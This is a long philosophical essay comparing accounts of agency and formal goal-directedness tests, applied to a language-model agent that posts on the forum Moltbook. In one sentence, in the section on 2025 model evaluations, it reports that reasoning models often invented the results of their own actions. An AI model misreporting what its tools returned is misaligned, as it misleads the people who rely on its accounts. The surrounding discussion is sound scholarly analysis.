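In 2024 Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the best language-model systems were not yet agents, though two of them together had most of what an agent needs. One was a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues had filled with characters that ran on ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph about its identity, called the seed memory, to which the software added a record of what the character did and occasional summaries of that record. When the researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, three of these invited more, and the characters that accepted changed their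 plans for the day. The other system, Coscientist, designed and ran real chemistry experiments with a web search, a document reader, a code runner and laboratory equipment. It could not add to these four tools, and it kept no memory between experiments. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the town's memory with Coscientist's ability to act in the real world, and letting the system make new tools. They thought such systems might exist by the time their paper came out.

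An OpenClaw agent is close to what they described. Its persona file serves as a seed memory, its notes supply a history, and it acts on the open web. It extended its repertoire when it downloaded Moltbook's instructions, and an agent with permission to run code can write more tools for itself. Its history fits less well because researchers have found OpenClaw's memory unreliable between sessions.

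New goals are the hardest part to establish. The reply about memory and selves does not show one, because the persona file and the checklist already pointed the agent towards such threads. Suppose that over several weeks the agent followed one argument from thread to thread, saved notes about it and began to seek out other agents that had lost their memories. If nothing in its instructions mentioned this, it would have acquired a goal in much the way the monkey did. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil worry that putting too much into a seed memory could stunt a system's development as an individual, so a file that dictates the agent's opinions would leave the agent less to decide for itself than a file with three adjectives.

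The threshold may be too easy to meet. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that the characters in the simulated town definitely fit their model and are arguably genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues had compared the same characters to animated Disney figures and disclaimed genuine agency for them. The model describes what shapes and limits a choice, but deliberately leaves out how a system makes one. Music recommendation software also has a history, a growing catalogue and an audience whose habits it changes. It fails to qualify only because the model requires new goals, so the threshold depends almost entirely on what counts as a new goal.

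### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a system with memories and goals is still not an agent unless the goals arise from its own existence. They use a definition that Barandiaran and other colleagues published in 2009. It has three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

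A system has individuality if it produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so sets itself apart from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, makes the molecules that make up the cell, including its membrane.

Normativity means that a system's self-maintenance creates standards of good and bad for it, without anyone having to assign them. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the metabolism running, and a poison is bad because it breaks the metabolism down.

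Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with the environment and regulates them according to its own norms. A bacterium that moves itself up a sugar gradient meets this condition. A hospital patient whose nurse does everything for him does not, because the care serves his needs but is not his own action.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that human habits, and not only chemistry, can meet these conditions by forming a second kind of self-sustaining individual. For example, someone who sees herself as a philosopher reads, argues and struggles to write well, and these activities maintain the identity her goals come from.

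A language model does not meet the individuality condition because people build, power and maintain it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. Barandiaran and Almendros consider as candidates the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform that text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running. The forum agent's account name and folder of files are further candidates. Its owner could replace the model and keep the folder, or copy the folder to a second computer and have two agents with the same past.

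It fails on normativity because nothing it does puts its existence at risk. If the owner switched off the timer for a year, the files would stay on the disk and the agent could resume where it had stopped, whereas an animal that stopped eating for a year would die. The standard used to train the model, a measure of error, also came from outside it. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "purpose-structured", meaning their output has the form of purposeful behaviour because they learned from texts by people with purposes.

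One piece of their evidence is out of date. They write that a language model can often find its mistake when asked, but never realises it has made one without being prompted. But their technical overview describes newer "reasoning" models with built-in self-evaluation, and an agent that receives an error message from a tool can try another approach without human help. Their argument does not need this evidence, since a system can correct an error even if it has nothing to lose by making one.

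They conclude that language models only partly fail the test of interactional asymmetry. A bare model is reactive, because a prompt sets it off and its output follows from that prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency through notes and photographs he leaves himself. When software feeds a model's output back to it and adds memory, planning and tools, the model can partly influence the conditions that shape its later output.

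By this reasoning, a scheduled wake-up changes little, because the timer's stored message still triggers the model from outside. But an outside trigger doesn't rule out action, since an owner woken by an alarm clock is still the source of what she does that morning. Agency depends on how much of its later activity a system regulates for itself, so memory matters more than the timer. The agent's notes from noon influence what it does at four o'clock. It also wrote the checklist entry that sends it to the forum, although on Moltbook's instructions. If it could also reset its timer and decide what to wake up for, it would be even closer to being the source of its activity.

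Better memory and a more flexible timer can bring the system closer to interactional asymmetry but cannot make it fully meet that condition, because the definition ties the condition to normativity. An agent has to regulate its interactions by norms that it generated itself, and Barandiaran and Almendros find no such norms in a language model.

An opponent could use their allowance for habits against them. Some OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own persona files. Suppose one of them describes itself as a sceptic, argues like one, records the arguments and then sharpens the description, so that every round strengthens the next. This looks rather like a habit that sustains an identity. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that habits fade without practice, while the file will stay the same even if the agent never runs again. But then their argument depends on fragility, and people who do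 not already take living things as their model may wonder why only something fragile can have a real goal.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros about which systems are agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because their reactions seem to depend on their kind and not on what they have learned as individuals. Barandiaran and Almendros treat the bacterium as a paradigm of agency. A language-model agent with a long and eventful history could pass Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold but fail the conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros think a bacterium meets. Accounts of agency therefore can't be ranked so that a system that passes a harder test has also passed all the easier ones.

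Barandiaran and Almendros do not consider language models trivial, even though the models fail their conditions for agency. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". They also distinguish operations, which machines carry out, from actions, which agents perform. They use "task" for anything that can be either. In these terms, the forum agent completed the task of replying to a post without performing an action.

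### Values of one's own

A bacterium keeps itself alive but is not accountable for what it does, so full agency must require more than self-preservation. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They think current AI lacks even basic agency, because it pursues objectives that others set in advance and does not learn from experience in real time. The objection about learning applies better to a chatbot than to an agent that keeps notes, though the notes do not change the model itself.

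An autonomous agent, as they describe it, must have values that are its own and not the product of manipulation or oppression, and the skills to set its own goals, choose and reflect. Part of this is being able to want something and also want to have that want, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Choice requires a decent range of options. In an example they borrow from Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit can decide to drink his drop of water now or later, but he is not directing his life. An autonomous agent can also examine and change the values that guide it.

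The forum agent has plenty of options, since it can answer any thread or none, but its values are a problem. Formosa and colleagues liken current AI systems to people whose values formed under severe oppression, because training and feedback imposed the systems' "values" and the systems cannot critically revise them. Suppose another agent complains about rudeness and the forum agent deletes "blunt" from its persona file. It has revised a value, but the default OpenClaw template invites agents to edit that file, and training probably taught the model to give way to complaints. Better evidence would be a revision that went against both the template and the training, made for reasons the agent kept to afterwards.

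Moral agency requires more than acting purposefully. A bear that steals food from campers acts purposefully, but it is not blameworthy because it is not subject to moral requirements. Formosa and colleagues allow that future AI systems could have limited moral agency without consciousness.

### Agency as a status that people grant

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to things, in social life, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside a single system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denied that agency is a measurable quantity and found it unhelpful to speak of having more or less of it. Like Coeckelbergh, they think agency depends on others, but he was concerned with how a thing appears to someone, while they are concerned with whether people hold it to account.

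Timaite and Castelle take their framework from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Both can be shared among several people and machines, as when a person sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. Timaite and Castelle judge that Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of an agent includes control and design but nothing from accountability.

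To find out whether people really treat an AI system as an agent, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking its users whether they would blame it for a failure, hold it answerable for what it did, or give it a present and expect one back. In 2025 they expected at least some of these questions to sound absurd. Blame, for example, would be pointless because the models did not keep learning. It is less pointless for an agent with memory files. If the owner scolds the forum agent for insulting someone, it can save a note and behave better next week, although she could get the same result by writing the note herself.

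This reply to the question about blame also exposes a weakness in Timaite and Castelle's position. Whether blame makes sense depends on the system's capacity to remember it and change. Timaite and Castelle favour social licensing of AI agents, under which society would decide which systems may count as agents and who answers for them. But licensing also depends on capacities. Only an authority can grant a driving licence, and an examiner first checks whether the applicant can drive. A sensible licensing body for AI agents would similarly want to know much of what Chai and Railton list.

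The relational view is more persuasive about groups, where it is often unclear which system acted. In the case of the faulty program, for example, neither agent made the repair alone. If agency can be spread over several participants, nobody has to pick one of them as the real agent, and the group may include the owners.

Chai and Railton also accept that groups can be agents, but for a different reason. They think a corporation pursues goals that do not reduce to those of its members, and it can also outlive them, own property that belongs to none of them and pay a fine as a unit. A group of AI agents could similarly have all seven of Chai and Railton's capacities even if no single member did. For example, one agent might watch the forum, another might make plans and a third might post.

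For Timaite and Castelle, this division of labour would not be enough, because somebody also has to hold the group answerable. Courts do this with companies, but nobody yet does it with a thread on Moltbook, which has no bank account and no representative. The agents in the thread might praise, blame and demand explanations from each other, but it is doubtful whether this makes them a group agent. Timaite and Castelle quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues: "not all entities can grant agency". If only people and their institutions can grant it, agents that deal exclusively with one another do not become a group agent, however well they coordinate. If AI agents could grant it too, a group could become an agent because its members said so, even if nobody outside the group had agreed to answer for the damage it did.

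Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which companies escape liability by having the law treat their products as persons. Groups of agents would make this easier, since each owner could blame someone else's agent.

### The accounts compared

The verdicts below come from applying each account's conditions to the forum agent. Barandiaran and Almendros reached their own verdicts about language models, and Formosa and colleagues reached theirs about current AI in general.

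| Account | What an agent must have | Verdict on the forum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak sense | Autonomy, social ability, reactivity, pro-activeness | Passes, with modest pro-activeness |
| *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* | Generation of actions, a model of outcomes, adaptation | Passes to a degree; adapts through context only |
| Chai and Railton | Seven capacities, each held in degrees | An agent with an uneven profile: strong in representation and planning, limited in learning |
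| Standard theory of action | Acts caused in the right way by the agent's own intention, or by its beliefs and desires | Possible pass for a functionalist; fails for Keshet |
| Martela, functional free will | Behaviour that nobody can explain without goals, alternatives and intentions | Probably passes |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Accessible history, adaptive repertoire, environment, new goals of its own | Close; one reply does not show a new goal |
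| Barandiaran and Almendros | Individuality, normativity, interactional asymmetry | Fails the first two and partly meets the third |
| Formosa and colleagues, autonomous agency | Authentic values, and the skills to set goals, choose and reflect | Fails |
| Timaite and Castelle | Other people who hold it accountable | Not an agent unless people treat it as answerable |

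## Formal tests for telling agents from other systems

Two people can apply the same list of conditions to the forum agent and still disagree, because words such as "goal" and "adapt" leave a lot to judgement. Several groups of researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace some of that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Their tests don't depend on any view about consciousness, and most use only evidence from behaviour.

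### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". As an agent, it chooses whatever best serves a goal, with occasional mistakes. An experimenter records what the system does and works out how probable that record is under each description. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

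Probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability of the recorded behaviour over every goal on the experimenter's list, and D is its average probability over every input-output rule.

A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves counts as an agent. Although it only reacts to the board, a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is borderline because the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

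Orseau and colleagues tested the formula by steering a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent would have one of the balloons as its goal, while a device would follow a rule based on what was in front of it and its last move. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the formula classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it moved randomly, the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device, though neither description fitted well.

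For the forum agent, an observer might compare the goal "keep discussions going" with the rule "if a post mentions memory, object to it". But nobody has a complete list of the goals or rules that could explain a piece of writing, and a different list could change the result. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

### Changing what an action brings about

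A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Because it reduces the flow of water perfectly, a test that looks only at actual behaviour could mistake it for an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, and proposes an experiment that tests whether a system would adapt if its circumstances changed. The rock would stay as it was if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

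One definition of an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* bases its definition of functional agency on this idea.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and gives the mouse time to find out. If the mouse starts going left, its earlier choice depended on what going right would bring about. Making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way should also reverse its choice.

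Two further checks show what the system is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. A mouse that was choosing for the consequences should then stop responding to changes in the cheese. The second check separates end goals from sub-goals by removing an outcome's effects on everything else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in how slippery the floor is, because reaching a particular square was only a sub-goal. Kenton and colleagues turned these checks into algorithms that identify decisions and goals from experimental results. They proved the algorithms correct under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

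The same experiment would work on the forum agent. Suppose a researcher runs two private copies of Moltbook. In the first, blunt replies usually get answers and polite ones get none, and in the second the reverse is true. The agent visits one copy for several weeks and then the other, and saves notes about what happens. If it writes bluntly in the first and politely in the second, its tone seems to depend on which replies get answers. Language models tend to copy the tone of what they read, so the threads would have to be equally polite in both copies. As a further check, the researcher could tell the agent that nobody will see its replies. If it had been adjusting its tone to get answers, it would no longer have a reason to do so.

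An agent that stayed blunt throughout would be harder to interpret. It may not have detected the change, because OpenClaw's memory can be unreliable, so the researcher should repeat the test with the new pattern stated in the prompt. Or its goal may be something other than getting answers, such as getting upvotes or staying in character, so a negative result is evidence only against the goal that the researcher varied.

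Whether adaptation during training counts depends on which system the researcher is testing. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat alone fails the test, while the thermostat together with its design process passes. They conclude the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally is not.

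The forum agent's adaptation during training counts towards a larger system that includes the company and its staff. If the company's testers had rewarded politeness more, the company would have produced a politer model. To show that the agent on the owner's computer passes by itself, a researcher would need to find that it adapts while in use. The agent has a reasonable chance of passing, because it can adapt through its notes.

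### Scoring a supposed goal in bits

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The experimenter first names the available actions and a goal. The next step is to build a set of predictors, one for each level of success that a system could have at that goal. Each predictor is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and some degree of competence. The experimenter then picks the predictor that fits the observed behaviour best and compares it with pure guessing:

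Score = average of [log₂ (probability the predictor gave to the action taken) − log₂ (1 / number of actions)]

If the system makes several decisions, their scores add up.

With two actions, guessing gives each a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so subtracting it adds 1. If the system serves the goal in a proportion p of cases, the best predictor also gives that action a probability of p. The formula becomes:

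Score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A system that always serves the goal scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 bit. One that serves it 80% of the time scores 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 = 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the first two cases using an example of a mouse and cheese, and get 0.69 and 0.19 because they use natural logarithms instead of base 2.

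A mouse that avoided the cheese every time would also score 1 bit, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can give such a system a negative score.

Easy goals produce low scores, even for a competent program, because they are easier to reach by luck. In one test, a program crossed a grid to reach a target area beside a cliff, always moving in the best possible way. Its score for reaching the target, in natural logarithms, was 37.8 when the target was one square, 16.8 when it was three squares long, and slightly higher, at 18.9, when it was four. "Post something" would therefore be a poor goal for testing the forum agent, since almost anything it writes would achieve it.

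The experimenter also has to choose a goal beyond the action itself. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of producing that response. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against its own text would reveal little. A better goal to test for in the forum agent would be getting an answer to its reply.

The target must also include the agent's instructions. Suppose the checklist tells the agent to agree with the newest post on half its visits and disagree on the other half, and the agent always complies. It scores 0 bits when tested against the goal of agreeing, the same as an agent that tosses a coin, but 1 bit per visit when tested against the goal of following the checklist. An observer who could not see the checklist would miss that goal.

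The score is worse than the mouse experiment at separating end goals from sub-goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer one. If replies could win upvotes only by drawing answers, an agent seeking upvotes would score at least as high for seeking answers. To tell which was the end goal, a researcher would have to break the connection between answers and upvotes and see whether the agent still tried to get answers. The score also applies only to the situations where the researcher measured it, so a goal that predicts the agent's behavior well in quiet threads may predict it poorly in an argument.

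### Language models tested in 2025 and 2026

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure only on small grid worlds. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a different one for language models. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has, and they wanted to measure only the second. Their formula is:

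Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices would give a height of 15 centimetres and the model's abilities would allow 17, a tower of 16.5 centimetres scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower those abilities allow.

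In the experiment, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error, so a careful builder would take several. Everitt and colleagues also tested each model's measuring ability separately by giving it a single block and asking only for its height. Models that were reasonably good at this often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step in building a tower. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia as distractions.

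Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that they were fully goal-directed. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically because these often invented the results of their own actions. All eight models have much newer successors, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The experimenters also set the goal, so the scores measure how fully a model pursues a task it has been given. The forum agent has no such task with a measurable result.

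Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a complete map of a grid and had it move one square at a time to a goal. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

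In another set-up, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and got through the door in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. This is close to a small version of the experiment Kenton and colleagues propose, because the researchers changed what picking up the key would do. The model adapted, though not completely. On a grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of them, compared with 76% without a key, but over about a hundred runs that difference could be due to chance.

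Someone who saw only the runs with useless keys might conclude that the model wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals, partly because a system can fail through lack of ability and one with the wrong goals might behave well when that serves them. They therefore trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense on the model's own map. This is better evidence of representation than a persuasive forum post, but it comes from one model in a world where nothing was hidden and nobody responded to the model.

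### Verdicts that depend on a frame

In each of these tests, the experimenter first chooses something, such as a list of goals or a target. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They divide the 2009 definition that Barandiaran and Almendros also use into four parts: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. A frame is a set of decisions about how to apply the four parts. They offer no formula and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. On their view, an experimenter would have to state the frame before judging whether a system is an agent.

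The boundary of the forum agent could enclose just the model, or also its files and timer. The timer starts the agent every thirty minutes, so the agent starts itself only if the timer is inside the boundary.

The source that a test identifies for an action depends on which causes the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a causal diagram omits a real decision, their method will label the effects of that decision as decisions. If a diagram omits the owner's choice of the word "blunt", the method could therefore label the agent's bluntness as the agent's own decision.

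Attributing a goal to a system requires a frame, because every behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The experimenter needs a principle for excluding such goals. One candidate is to count only goals that help predict the system's behaviour.

Adaptation matters most for the experiment with two copies of Moltbook. When an agent reads its notes and becomes polite, its behaviour changes only because its input has changed. The model inside it still responds to any given input exactly as it did before. The agent adapts if the notes count as part of its policy, but follows a fixed rule if they count as part of what it observes.

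Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. Several boundaries may be possible without being equally good. For instance, leaving out an agent's memory files makes it harder to predict, because its actions depend on what it wrote there earlier. The argument also applies to people, since someone holding a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick, so it gives no special reason to deny agency to AI. Barandiaran and Almendros could add that a bacterium needs sugar whatever goal an observer ascribes to it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can still measure it. A sensible researcher would repeat a test in several reasonable frames and trust the result more if it stayed the same.

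Even a stable verdict would not show whose goal the agent is pursuing. Kenton and colleagues found that their method treats a human and a robot as a single agent when they have the same goal, and the same could happen with an owner and her forum agent. The triangle that headed for the magenta balloon was rated an agent at odds of over 900 to one, although an experimenter had chosen every move.

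## Whether indirect human instruction cancels agency

Even if the forum agent passed all of these tests, a sceptic could say that it does nothing of its own, because people wrote its instructions, designed the forum and trained its model. The strength of this objection depends on what those people decided beforehand, and the same reply can be produced in very different ways.

### One reply, four histories

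In each version below, the agent posts the same sentence in the thread about memory and selves: "A woman who loses her diary is still the woman who wrote it."

In the dictated version, the owner types the sentence and tells the agent to post it. She wants to needle a friend whose agent started the thread. The agent only has to find the thread and submit the text.

In the assigned version, she asks the agent to post something about memory and the self, then goes to lunch. The agent looks for a suitable thread, chooses an objection to raise and decides how to word it.

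In the in-character version, she has not sent the agent anything for weeks. The timer starts a run, the checklist directs the agent to the forum, and its persona file describes the agent as fond of philosophy.

In the stray version, the agent's persona file is about bicycles. Its owner restores old ones and set up the agent to collect tips. None of the agent's files mentions memory, selves or philosophy, but another agent posts about these topics and it replies.

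| Version | End goal | Sub-goals | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated | Owner | Owner, apart from the routine steps of posting | Owner | Owner |
| Assigned | Owner | Agent | Owner chose the subject, agent wrote the rest | Owner |
| In-character | Owner and forum designers, in general terms | Agent | Agent, guided by the persona file and training | Timer |
| Stray | Forum designers, in very general terms | Agent | Another agent raised the subject, and the agent answered from its training | Timer, once the other post was up |

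"Agent" in the table means only that the model, running in its loop, produced the thing in question.

The timing matters least, just as a person's actions are still her own when an alarm clock wakes her. The end goal in the stray version is the hardest to identify. Moltbook's checklist instructed the agent to look at new posts and take part, but a comment on a thread about cheese would have served that goal equally well. A single sentence is weak evidence that the agent had a goal of its own, such as defending a view about selves, because a model trained to continue conversations will answer almost anything. A person may also have been more directly involved than it seems, since the other agent's owner could have told that agent to raise the subject that morning.

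### Borrowed goals

The sceptic argues that an agent pursues goals of its own, and that every goal the forum agent pursues came from a person. If both premises are true, the forum agent is not an agent in any of the four versions, including the stray one, where the goal came from a forum designer who had never heard of the owner.

Computer scientists had to deal with borrowed goals when they began to build software assistants. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort everything into objects, agents and autonomous agents. They write their definitions in Z, a notation based on set theory that programmers use to specify software. An object is anything with a set of actions it is capable of and a set of perceivable features. The other two definitions build on it:

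Agent = object + at least one goal

Autonomous agent = agent + at least one motivation

For Luck and d'Inverno, a goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and it may belong to somebody else. An empty coffee cup on a table is an object. When someone fills it, the cup becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it becomes an object again when nobody has a use for it. A waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea may see it as an agent or an object, depending on whether he thinks it belongs to the customer at the table. Luck and d'Inverno count the cup as an agent because it serves somebody's goal, without claiming that it has a goal in any inner sense.

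On these definitions the sceptic's first premise is false, and the forum agent counts as an agent even when its reply is dictated. But this does little to answer the sceptic, because "agent" here is used roughly as in "travel agent", for one who acts for another, and a cup has none of the capacities that Chai and Railton list.

If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous and say that their goals come from motivations, which are desires or preferences. Greed, for example, is a motivation because it does not describe a particular state of affairs, but it might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They also imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power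 runs low and the goal of pausing when it is close to overheating.

The sceptic could therefore make the weaker claim that borrowed goals exclude autonomy. But the forum agent's goals may not all be borrowed in this sense. "Fond of philosophy" does not describe a state of affairs, and it leads to goals such as answering a particular thread, so it looks more like a motivation. The owner wrote it, but an engineer would have had to build the robot's hunger too. In *Autonomy*, a later short paper, Luck and d'Inverno accept that designers can give an agent motivations that guide and constrain it from within.

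Luck and d'Inverno do require a motivation to be "non-derivative", meaning that it does not come from some further goal or preference. The phrase in the persona file probably fails this condition, because the model acts on it only because it has learned to follow instructions. A trained readiness to do what the prompt asks is a better candidate for the agent's basic motivation. If so, the in-character agent is autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, but its autonomy rests on that readiness rather than on caring about philosophy.

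Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, treats autonomy as a relation, so a system is always autonomous from something in particular, such as its surroundings or another agent. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) also distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goal itself. In the later lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) calls the second kind goal autonomy and treats it as the complete form, in which the system has its own goals.

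This describes the forum agent more exactly than a plain yes or no. In the assigned version, the agent has executive autonomy from its owner in finding a thread and wording an objection, but no goal autonomy from her. In the stray version, it is autonomous from her with respect to the subject, because nothing she wrote suggested that subject. It is less autonomous from the forum's designers, who told it to take part, and from the company that trained it to answer.

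#### Acting on orders

Employees also pursue goals that other people give them. A clerk whose manager tells her to answer a customer's letter does not choose the goal, the subject or the deadline, but people still consider her an agent. If pursuing someone else's goal ruled out agency, much of what people do at work would not count as action.

Castelfranchi explains how a person can make someone else's goal their own. He calls this goal adoption, which means taking on a goal because one believes someone else has it. The adopter must be able to refuse and must have a motive for not refusing. The motive may be kindness, a shared aim or private advantage, as with Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner out of self-interest. Following an order can be goal adoption too. A clerk told to handle a letter adopts that goal because she wants her wages or likes the customer, and she could refuse by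 throwing the letter away.

The comparison defeats the sceptic's argument as it stands, because it shows that pursuing a goal set by someone else does not make one any less of an agent. But the two cases may differ. The clerk pursues her manager's goal because she has other goals that did not come from her manager, such as paying her rent. It is unclear whether the forum agent has any such goals.

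Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that a system adopts, learns or works out by reasoning from goals that it is simply given. Given goals may come from evolution, be engineered by designers, or be "written from outside" with no real choice. Human hunger is an evolved goal, and a model's tendency to be helpful is an engineered one. Both are given, yet people still regard their hunger as their own even though they never chose it. The sceptic would have to explain why a goal from natural selection can be somebody's own while a goal from a training process cannot. Barandiaran and Almendros explain this by tying real goals to keeping oneself alive, but then the objection no longer rests on the goals being borrowed.

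The persona file is harder to classify, because it might be an order that the agent adopts or it might simply write the agent's goals. The software pastes the file into the prompt before the model starts, so the agent does not seem to have a chance to turn it down. But language models refuse some of what their prompts ask for. An experimenter could add a line telling the agent to humiliate newcomers to the forum. If the agent obeyed this line as readily as the one about philosophy, the file would seem to write its goals. If it consistently ignored the line and followed the rest, the system would at least have a way to accept some instructions and reject others. That ability would come from training, so this result would show adoption only to someone who already accepts that an engineered motive can be a real one.

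An AI agent can also get its end goal from people and still work out much of its behavior on its own. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. People set its end goal of winning, but it found moves that no human had taught it, and its developers said that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton add that agency does not inherently require goals set from outside, since people and other animals revise their end goals as well as their plans. The AI agents they describe mostly do not revise their end goals, so the in-character agent would be more of an agent if it could decide to give up philosophy.

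### What sets off an act and what shapes it

The owner's prompt at lunchtime and the company's training run a year earlier are different kinds of causes of the assigned reply. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes a trigger produce that effect and not another. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Similarly, a cold night triggers a thermostat to switch on the heating, and an electrician's wiring explains why the thermostat switches on the heating instead of ringing the doorbell.

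A direct prompt and the timer's stored message are both triggering causes. Training is a structuring cause because it doesn't trigger anything at four o'clock, but explains why the message that arrives then leads to a comment about diaries rather than random characters. The forum's design is also mostly a structuring cause.

The persona file has features of both a structuring cause and a triggering cause. It stays the same for weeks and explains why the timer's message leads to philosophy, but the software sends it again on every run, together with the trigger. It is probably best to count it as a structuring cause of what the agent does over those weeks, though the owner can change the agent's behavior in a minute by editing a page of text, which is faster than anyone can retrain a model.

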